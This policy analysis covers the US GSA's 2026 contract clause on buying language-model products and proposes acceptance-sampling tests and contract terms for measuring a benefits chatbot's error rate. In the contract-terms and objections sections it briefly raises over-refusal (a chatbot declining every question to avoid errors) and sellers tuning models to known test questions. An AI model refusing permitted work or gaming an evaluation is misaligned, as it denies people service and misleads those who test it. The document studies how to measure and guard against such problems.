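GSA published a revised draft for comment on 17 June. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) lists the government's right to run its own tests among the terms that stayed largely the same. The biggest change was that the June draft covered only large language models, while the March draft had covered AI systems of every kind. A facial-recognition product or a program that scores benefit claims would therefore have fallen outside the clause, even though outsiders have long experience measuring such systems.

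GSA issued the final version of the clause on 28 September in memo RGO-2026-01, and it took effect on 19 October. It applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes into or comes out of that model. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the clause covers chatbots, agents and AI-enabled document tools. It generally doesn't cover a contractor's internal use of AI, such as drafting a report with a chatbot the government never uses.

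The main terms changed as follows:

| Term | March draft | June draft | Issued in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's own automated tests | Allowed at any time | Largely unchanged | Kept |
| Access to a successor model | "Reasonable effort" to give 30 days for major versions and 15 for minor ones, before the old model goes | Access alongside the old model for a minimum period | "Best efforts" to give access when an outside provider retires the model |
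| Planned material changes | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice, for a longer list of changes | 30 days' notice |
| Changes that make bias, safeguards or performance materially worse | Notice within 7 days of identifying them | Same | 7 days' notice |
| Suspension | Until the seller fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |
| Suppliers behind the seller | Seller answers for their compliance | Separate clauses for four kinds of supplier, or signed attestations | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
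| Cost of shutting a system down after the government ends a contract for breach | Seller pays reasonable costs if it broke the neutrality rules | Capped, but with the percentage left blank | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

Under the final clause, quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government may still assess a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors that it chooses. Test questions also appear to remain protected. The final definition of government data includes what the government submits to a model, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), and sellers may not train on such data unless the contract expressly allows it.

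It is less clear whether sellers still have to supply testing tools. Neither FedScoop nor Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) mentions that duty when describing the final clause. The right to test would be much less useful without a way to automate testing. An employee typing in one question a minute would need about two working days to enter 1,000 questions, and about three months to enter the 30,000 needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

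The final clause also keeps a narrower form of grey-box access. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, a system that reasons, retrieves documents or acts in several steps must make a summary of its recorded steps available, including through an API. The summary doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning. It could show an agency which document led to a wrong answer, but it wouldn't reveal a hidden objective.

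### Successor models and change notices

An agency with access to both the old and new models can ask each the same questions. Suppose it asks 1,000 questions, and only the old model fails on six of them while only the new model fails on 22. If the two were equally reliable, a split at least that lopsided would occur less than once in 200 tests, so the agency would have good reason to delay switching. Comparing the new model's results with last year's would give weaker evidence, because the documents and settings around the model might also have changed.

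The final clause makes this comparison less certain. According to Legal 500, when an outside provider decides to retire a model, the seller must tell the government within five business days of learning about it and make best efforts to provide access to the successor. A reseller can't keep an old model running if the developer has switched it off, so the softer "best efforts" wording is realistic. But an agency may then have to judge the new model without being able to test it against the old one.

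Change notices are useful for deciding when to test again. But the seven-day notice may come late, because a seller can report a decline only after someone has noticed it. Anthropic's 2025 routing error, for example, began weeks before the company understood it. The notice also covers only material changes that have a material effect, and sellers may judge this differently from their customers. If a chatbot's failure rate rose from 1.4% to 2%, the reseller might call the change minor, but an agency answering a million questions a year would give about 6,000 more wrong answers.

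The final clause gives the government more power to suspend a system. Earlier drafts let it suspend a model until the seller had dealt with performance problems, so a seller could argue that no problem existed or that it had already fixed the problem. The government can now suspend a system at any time, so an agency can act on a worrying test result without first proving that there is a problem, provided it can manage without the system.

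### Can a reseller promise what it doesn't control?

Flow-down terms are contract terms that a seller must pass on to its own suppliers. They are important in AI because a federal agency often buys from a reseller or a company that combines several suppliers' products. The agency may have no contract with the model's developer, so it can get information from the developer only through the seller.

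Sellers objected that they might not be able to get the information either. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell to the government, argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors use someone else's model or build it into their own products. It said they therefore can't guarantee that the model is neutral, stop its provider from reading conversations, or force the provider to reveal intermediate steps. The June draft would have required a seller to certify within 30 days whether the model had been configured to comply with foreign law, which providers typically don't tell their customers. The Coalition wanted sellers excused whenever a provider refused to cooperate.

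The objection is reasonable for small resellers, which have little power over a leading developer. But the proposed remedy would leave the government with nobody to hold responsible, and a developer could avoid any term it disliked by selling through a reseller. A reseller that can't find out whether a product meets the government's terms can decline to sell it, although the government would then have fewer products to choose from.

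GSA's final version is a compromise that keeps the seller responsible for carrying out the clause but requires only "best efforts" to investigate its subcontractors. The seller can demonstrate compliance partly with their attestations and with existing audit or certification papers. The duties pass down to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or running the AI. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued for this in the summer, according to FedScoop, because "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

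This rule suits privacy better than measurement. A developer that serves its model through an API receives the government's questions and so comes under the clause. A developer that only licenses its weights to a hosting company may never see any government data, and so may fall outside the clause, even though it knows the most about the model's training and faults. The hosting company would then have to report changes to the deployed system but might be unable to answer questions about how the model was trained.

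### The dispute over neutrality

The March draft required sellers to make commercial efforts to ensure that their systems were neutral and did not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) notes that the June version dropped that example. The June version kept the wider ban on ideological dogmas and specified that sellers must not introduce partisan judgements through training data, further training, hidden instructions or the documents a model consults. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes the June terms as stricter than those in March.

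There is a reasonable case for some such rule. Millions of people with different politics may depend on a government chatbot, and they have good reason to object if it promotes one party's views or invents facts to support those views. A buyer can also specify what it wants. Even Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, agreed that models should be evaluated for bias. She told FedScoop in *‘Hallelujah’* that bias was a "significant problem" in various models.

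She objected to the other half of the test because nobody has defined "unsolicited ideological content", so officials could call a view they disliked ideological and refuse to work with the company. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the technology companies with major objections to the June draft, including to its neutrality principles. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government purchasing at George Washington University, called the requirement technically and contractually unworkable.

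Tests can answer part of the question. Vought gave the example of testing pairs of prompts on political subjects. An agency could ask a model for 500 speeches supporting various policies and 500 opposing the same policies, then compare how often it refuses each kind. The agency could also ask about road repairs and passport forms, and count the answers that include an unrequested political opinion. Such tests could reliably reveal a large imbalance, but people would first have to decide which policies are true mirror images and whether a statement about climate change is science or ideology.

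Secrecy makes this disagreement worse, because a seller that never sees the test questions can't show that they were slanted. This would hardly matter for a test of arithmetic, because officials and sellers agree on the right answers.

GSA removed most of the neutrality wording in September. Sellers must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that this left less room for political misuse, although an official could still try to coerce a vendor. But the government can still test for unsolicited ideological content, and sellers must still supply documents about the neutrality principles on request. M-26-04 also remains in force, so agencies must include terms on those principles in their contracts even though GSA's clause no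 longer spells them out.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Earlier in 2026 the US government had used its purchasing power in a dispute over how it could use AI, rather than to measure a product. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might enable sabotage or spying.

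The designation was not a response to Claude failing a test. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's order, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism of the government. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case.

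GSA released its March draft shortly after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The draft gave the government a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred them from refusing work because of the seller's policies. In June, GSA narrowed the licence to the purposes of each contract but kept the ban on refusals.

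That ban is hard to reconcile with the rest of the clause. Sellers had to warn the government if a model's safeguards became weaker, but those safeguards are often refusals that follow the company's policies. An agency testing a model's safety would need to decide whether a refusal counted as a success or a breach of contract.

### California, Europe and Britain

Other governments ask sellers for different kinds of evidence:

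| Rule | What the seller mainly provides | Can the buyer measure the system? |
|---|---|---|
| M-26-04 | Documents, including the seller's own test results | The memorandum doesn't require it |
| GSA's final clause | Documents, notices and subcontractors' attestations | Yes, with its own automated tests |
| California's order N-5-26 | Attestations, under certifications that officials were to design | The order doesn't require it |
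| EU model clauses | Technical documents, records and cooperation with audits | Yes, if the buyer arranges an audit or writes tests into the contract |
| UK guidance | Answers to questions about AI use, and documents | Recommended, but the contract has to provide for it |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Executive Order N-5-26 in March 2026. It gave the state's purchasing and technology departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for AI vendors. Companies would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The order itself did not create a certification or set a test that products had to pass. With an attestation, the state can blame the company if a safeguard turns out not to exist, but it can't tell how often an existing safeguard fails.

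N-5-26 was also partly a response to the Anthropic dispute. It told the state's chief information security officer to review federal supply-chain designations, such as the Pentagon's, so that California could keep buying from a company if the state judged the designation improper.

The European Union's model contract clauses for AI are a voluntary template that public buyers can attach to a contract. A community of purchasing experts supported by the European Commission published the current version in March 2025. The template has a full set of terms for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as many used in hiring or deciding who gets public benefits, and a lighter set for others. The full set turns the Act's requirements into promises to the buyer, covering risk management, training data, technical documents, logs, human oversight and accuracy. The parties write the promised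 level of accuracy into an annex, and the supplier has to cooperate with audits.

If the annex requires 95% of answers to be correct, an auditor can test whether the system meets that target. But the buyer has to choose the number and arrange the audit. The clauses also leave product acceptance and payment to the main contract, so a buyer with a weak contract could pay in full before finding that the system missed its target.

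Britain relies mostly on guidance. A 2025 procurement policy note suggests that public bodies ask bidders whether they used AI to write their bids and whether they will use it to provide the service. The answers are for information and don't affect a bidder's score. A department may learn from them that it is about to buy AI, a necessary first step, but it will learn little about whether the AI works.

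The British government's 2020 *Guidelines for AI Procurement* advise buyers to plan for testing throughout a system's life and to allow independent audits. Central departments must also publish records describing many of the algorithmic tools they use, and they need suppliers' help to complete them. Departments still have no automatic right to test a product. If the contract doesn't grant one, a department has to ask the seller's permission or query the system through the account it has bought, and the seller's ordinary terms may forbid some tests.

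## How could a purchasing rule require independent measurement, and what could go wrong?

A right to test, like the one in GSA's clause, leaves open what the government will measure, who will do it and what happens if the product does badly. A purchasing rule could settle these points before anyone signs. Suppose a state agency wants to buy a chatbot that tells residents which benefits they can claim. Its contract could contain seven terms:

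| Term | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | No more than 0.5% of the chatbot's answers contain a serious error, meaning one that could make someone miss a benefit, miss a deadline or claim something they aren't entitled to |
| Tester | A named laboratory, which the agency chooses and pays, and which does no other business with the seller or the model's developer |
| Access | The tester may question the live chatbot at any time, through ordinary accounts and an automated connection, even if the usual terms of use forbid it |
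| Publication | The tester may publish its method and results after giving the seller ten working days to point out mistakes |
| Pass mark | No more than 6 serious errors in 600 questions, which the tester draws at random from those residents have asked |
| Repeat tests | Once a year, and after any change likely to affect the answers |
| Remedies | After a failure, the seller has 30 days to fix the chatbot and pass a second test with new questions. The agency can suspend the chatbot in the meantime, and can cancel without penalty if it fails again |

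The claim needs to be specific enough that two people would check it in the same way. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected to GSA's June draft, under which a model "must be truthful", because no current model can guarantee that. A limit on the error rate meets this objection because it allows some errors. The agency also needs a limit on unnecessary refusals, since a chatbot that declined every question would make no errors. It should also test each main language separately. If 10% of the questions are in Spanish, and the chatbot gets 5% of those wrong but makes no mistakes in English, its overall error rate is 0.5% and it would almost certainly pass.

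Naming the tester in the contract stops the seller from shopping around for a lenient one. The contract should also state that testing a product creates no other duties. ACT (2026), a trade association for small technology companies, noticed that the June draft defined a model's developer broadly enough to include someone who only tested it. Outside researchers could then have become responsible for the model's neutrality, which would have given them a good reason not to test it.

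The tester has to question the live chatbot because the reseller's instructions, documents and filters all affect the answers. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* reports that independent assessors often struggle to get the access they need, and suggests that demand from buyers could give companies a reason to provide it. A contract makes providing it an obligation. Publishing the results lets other agencies use them, and the ten-day period lets the seller correct mistakes but not block publication.

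The rule needs a sensible test for which changes require retesting. The June draft defined a material change as any modification that "could affect" a system's trustworthiness, security or operation. ACT pointed out that this might cover hundreds or thousands of routine adjustments a day, many of them automatic, and proposed "likely to affect" instead. That wording would also work for deciding when to retest. The yearly test is meant to catch changes that the seller thought harmless or never noticed.

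Both trade groups complained that the June draft set no minimum time for fixing a fault before the government could end a contract, and the Coalition suggested 30 or 60 days. To fix a fault, the seller's staff need to read the answers that failed. In April, four civil-society groups (CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC, 2026) warned that the March draft's limits on staff reading government data could stop companies from noticing and repairing faulty systems. The agency could give the seller the failed questions with personal details removed, and the tester would not use those questions again.

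### How many questions does the test need?

Manufacturers worked out this kind of test long before AI. In the 1920s, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks a random sample from a batch of goods and accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. For a chatbot with a true error rate of p, the chance of passing is

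P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up from k = 0 to k = c,

where n is the number of questions, c is the number of errors allowed, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k questions out of n. The formula assumes that the tester samples the questions independently.

With 600 questions and 6 errors allowed, a chatbot that makes serious errors 0.5% of the time passes 96.7% of the time. A chatbot with an error rate of 2% passes only 4.4% of the time. The test is much less decisive between these rates. A chatbot with an error rate of 1% passes 61% of the time, so an agency that can't tolerate that rate needs a different test. A chatbot that answers 200,000 questions a year would make about 1,000 serious errors at 0.5%, 2,000 at 1% and 4,000 at 2%.

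Most of the cost is people's time. Assume that a benefits specialist needs 15 minutes to settle the right answer to each question and 3 minutes to mark the chatbot's reply, that planning and reporting take another 40 hours, and that all this work costs $75 an hour. The 600-question test then takes 220 hours and costs $16,500. Sending the questions would probably add less than $100. On the same assumptions, other tests compare like this:

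| Acceptable error rate | Unacceptable error rate | Questions | Errors allowed | Acceptable chatbot passes | Unacceptable chatbot passes | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 150 | 0 | 47% | 5% | $6,400 |
| 0.5% | 2% | 600 | 6 | 97% | 4% | $16,500 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 3,150 | 22 | 95% | 5% | $74,000 |
| 0.05% | 0.2% | 6,000 | 6 | 97% | 5% | $138,000 |
| 0.005% | 0.02% | 60,000 | 6 | 97% | 5% | $1.35 million |

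The 150-question test saves about $10,000 and catches bad chatbots just as well, but it fails good ones more than half the time. Making both limits ten times stricter takes ten times as many questions. Telling 0.5% from 1% takes about five times as many questions as telling 0.5% from 2%.

The median value of more than 600 state AI contracts is about $1 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026). One 600-question test would cost less than 2% of that, and five yearly tests with new questions would cost about 8%. The 60,000-question test would cost more than the contract. Counting errors in a random sample is therefore practical for controlling mistakes that an agency can tolerate a few times in a thousand answers, but not mistakes that it can't tolerate at all.

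The number of attempts also matters. If a seller could keep retaking the test without fixing anything, a chatbot with a 2% error rate would have a 20% chance of passing at least once in five tries. Repeated testing can also penalize good sellers. Some state AI contracts run for a decade or more, and a chatbot with an error rate of exactly 0.5% has a 29% chance of failing at least one of ten yearly tests. Its chance of failing both a given test and its retest is only about 1 in 900. The model terms therefore allow one retest and let the agency cancel only after a second failure.

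### Who should do the testing?

The agency itself has some advantages as a tester because it has residents' questions, its staff know the benefits rules, and it can test the exact version it bought. But the Federation of American Scientists describes state and local agencies as often ill-equipped to evaluate an AI product's performance or negotiate its price. If 30 agencies buy similar chatbots and test them separately, each will also pay to work out how to do it.

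A shared government laboratory could do that work once. In March 2026, GSA and CAISI agreed to develop evaluation methods for USAi, a platform where federal employees can try AI models before their agencies buy them. The methods are meant to cover tests before deployment and measurements of performance afterwards, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). GSA expects the agreement to reduce duplicated work and lower costs, and promises guidelines and checklists for other agencies. But testing a model on GSA's platform can't measure how well a reseller's chatbot will answer from a state's own documents.

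The third possibility is a market of accredited testing companies whose results every agency accepts. FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, has worked roughly like this since 2011. A cloud company hires an accredited assessor to check its security, and agencies can reuse the resulting approval. A 2022 law requires agencies to presume that an existing approval is adequate, although they remain responsible for their own security and can ask for more than the approval covers.

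FedRAMP shows that agencies can share an assessment, but that a shared system can become slow and expensive. ACT cites industry estimates of $250,000 to several million dollars for an approval, plus upkeep that often exceeds $50,000 a year. The programme had 28 staff in September 2025 and hoped to return to 43, but its director, Pete Waterman, said "hiring is hard", according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025). FedScoop reported that the process was keeping OpenAI and Anthropic from immediately offering their models to the government through their own clouds. Agencies bought the models through contractors and cloud services that already had approval. If a testing requirement caused similar delays, it would push agencies towards resellers, which are least able to answer questions about a model.

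Two changes that FedRAMP proposed in January 2026 would be worth including in a purchasing rule from the start. One would make cloud companies report what they spend on outside assessors, according to *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process*. FedRAMP publishes no official cost figures, so both sides have had to argue from estimates. Crowell & Moring's *FedRAMP Proposes Updates to Authorization Process* explains the other, which would require approval documents in a format that agencies' software can read. Chatbot test results would be easier to reuse if every laboratory reported the product version, the source of the questions and the number of errors in the same format.

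The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive information, is a more worrying precedent. It began in November 2025 with self-assessments, and from 10 November 2026 it would have required many contractors to pass an outside audit. On 13 July the Pentagon suspended that step. Small suppliers had told Reuters that compliance was costing them hundreds of thousands of dollars and that waits for audits were long, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*. Some were reconsidering whether to do defence work at all. In September the department told its contracting officers to remove the outside audits from existing contracts as well, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*.

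More than 120,000 small contractors would have depended on about 100 approved assessors, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon CMMC Pause Explained* (2026). If every contractor needed an audit once every three years, each assessor would have had about 1,200 contractors to audit in that time, or more than one a day. A rule that required outside tests of every AI product the government buys could run into the same shortage of assessors. Starting with a few uses where errors do serious harm, such as benefits and medical advice, would give testers time to hire.

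The cost figures are a weak argument against outside audits. The US Small Business Administration put the cost for a small firm at about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment. About two-thirds of the cost would therefore remain without an outside assessor, presumably because most of it comes from meeting the security standard and documenting that. A chatbot seller wouldn't have to rebuild its computer systems to let an outsider test the chatbot with 600 questions. The Pentagon had earlier estimated only about $105,000 over three years for an outside certification, so the two agencies' figures probably cover different things.

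According to National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026), the Pentagon kept the underlying security rules and still relies on self-assessments and some government-led checks. Contractors who overstate their security can face claims under the False Claims Act, as AI vendors can.

Accessibility statements are a longer-running example of self-reporting. US law generally requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Sellers describe their products in a standard form, the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template, marking each requirement as supported, partly supported or not supported. The form makes products easy to compare, but the seller usually fills it in, so an agency that wants to be sure has to test the product. In 2015 the librarian Laura DeLancey compared completed forms with accessibility tests of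 the library databases they described, and found a substantial minority of the sellers' claims were wrong. Some of the errors may have been honest, because judging accessibility takes skill, but they would still have misled buyers.

The best arrangement for AI would probably combine the three. A shared laboratory could write the sampling plans and marking guides, and test each underlying model once for weaknesses that don't depend on the agency, such as a tendency to follow malicious instructions. Each agency could supply its own questions and have its specialists mark the answers. If an agency has no staff to spare, the laboratory could assign an accredited company and pay it from a common fund, so the seller never chooses its own tester. Agencies could accept one another's results for identical products, but a chatbot with new instructions or documents would need a new local test.

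### Objections from sellers

Complicated contracts are hardest on small sellers. A typical ACT member has fewer than ten developers, no lawyer and no compliance staff, and a single outside legal review can use up much of the profit on a government contract. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, also warned that GSA's June draft could burden small businesses disproportionately, and asked for a phased timetable. The model terms have little direct cost for the seller, who mainly has to provide accounts, because the agency pays for the test. However, a $16,500 test adds 33% to the cost of a $50,000 purchase, which might lead an agency to avoid small contracts.

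An agency can use fewer test questions when mistakes do less harm. On a 200-question test that allows 6 errors, a chatbot that gives office opening hours would pass 97% of the time if its error rate were 1.5%, and 4% of the time if it were 6%. That test would cost about $7,500. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that states adjust their reviews of AI purchases to the level of risk, as San José and Colorado do. ACT would apply GSA's clause according to how much government data a model receives and how sensitive the data is. That makes sense for privacy rules, but an accuracy test should depend on the harm a wrong answer can do, because a benefits chatbot could cost someone their rent money even if it never received their name.

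Resellers object that they can't grant access to a model they don't control. A black-box test doesn't require them to, because the tester only has to query the product the reseller already sells. The developer's terms of use may still forbid automated testing or the publication of results, and the Coalition reports that the major providers don't negotiate their standard terms with its members. It suggested that GSA negotiate with the leading developers itself and publish a list of those it has accepted. This may be the most useful proposal in the trade groups' comments, because a single negotiation could secure testing permission for every agency and reseller.

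The Coalition also wants sellers to be liable only for problems they caused. This is reasonable when the government claims extra costs, such as the cost of shutting a system down, but less reasonable when the agency only wants to stop paying. A resident who loses a benefit because of a wrong answer is no better off if the fault lay in the model, and the reseller, unlike the resident, could have chosen another model.

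Some sellers may decide not to sell to the government. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, warned that GSA's March draft could seriously damage the government's adoption of AI, according to ARI, an advocacy group. But the draft also contained terms much more controversial than testing, such as the licence for any lawful use, so the warning doesn't show that sellers would refuse a well-designed test. ACT argued more specifically that companies will raise their prices to cover the risk of failing a test they couldn't see. Suppose the penalty costs a seller $100,000. A seller whose chatbot has an error rate of 0.5% would expect to lose about $3,300 per test if one failure triggered the penalty, but only about $110 if it took two failures in a row. The retest removes most of the reason to charge more, at least for sellers whose chatbots have low error rates.

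A single city also has little bargaining power. States often buy through cooperative agreements, in which one state negotiates a contract that other states and local governments can adopt. Sellers would find it harder to refuse a large group of buyers. But the Federation of American Scientists warns that such agreements can lock many governments into the same terms, so a badly written test would affect all of them.

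### Expertise, gaming and politics

Governments may not have enough staff to use a right to test. The civil-society groups that commented in April described the federal government's capacity to buy and use AI responsibly as "at an all-time low", with fewer staff and tighter resources than ever. State contracts also suggest limited capacity. The Federation of American Scientists studied thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of their provisions were boilerplate, while only 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability.

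This objection is stronger against tests for dangerous capabilities or hidden objectives than against the benefits test. Benefits staff can already tell right answers from wrong ones, and a shared laboratory could supply the statistics. The reliance on boilerplate could even help, since agencies that copy most of their contract language could copy a good testing clause. But someone at the agency still has to read the results and be willing to suspend a product that colleagues depend on.

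Sellers might also tune their models to pass the test, and ACT accepts that a company could do this if it knew the specific questions in advance. But it objects that under the June draft, a seller might learn how the government had tested its product only when the government was already moving to end the contract. It asked for a general description of the benchmarks that stays fixed from the day of signing. The agency could publish its definition of a serious error, the range of topics, the sampling method and some old questions, and keep only the new questions secret. If a seller prepared by studying real questions from across the whole benefits system, that work would mostly improve its chatbot.

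Teaching to the test does more damage when the test covers only part of the job. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, made a similar point about CMMC, saying that "compliance doesn't equal security" and calling it a check at one point in time, according to MeriTalk. The benefits test has the same weakness if residents' questions change and the tester keeps drawing from last year's questions.

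Political misuse is the hardest problem to solve. In April, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC argued that nobody can technically define or measure "ideological neutrality". In August, EPIC (2026) added that letting the government use its own benchmarks for undefined principles would give officials wide discretion over which models comply. Developers could then face pressure to adjust their models to suit an administration. ACT warned on behalf of businesses that the tests could change with a new president or agency head, or because an official disliked how a company had negotiated. GSA has since removed most of the neutrality wording, but its final clause still lets the government test for "other factors" that it chooses.

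The model terms leave less room for this, because a seller can fail only on the claim in its contract. The law determines whether a full-time student can receive food assistance, so a seller that disagrees with the marking can cite the regulation. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked for roughly this when she called, in comments to FedScoop, for requirements that contractors and "the relatively educated public" can understand. An official could still test a disfavoured company more often or choose harder questions for it. A fixed schedule and a random draw make that more difficult, and publication makes it easier to notice. None of these terms would stop a government from dropping a company for reasons unrelated to any test, as Trump did when he ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.
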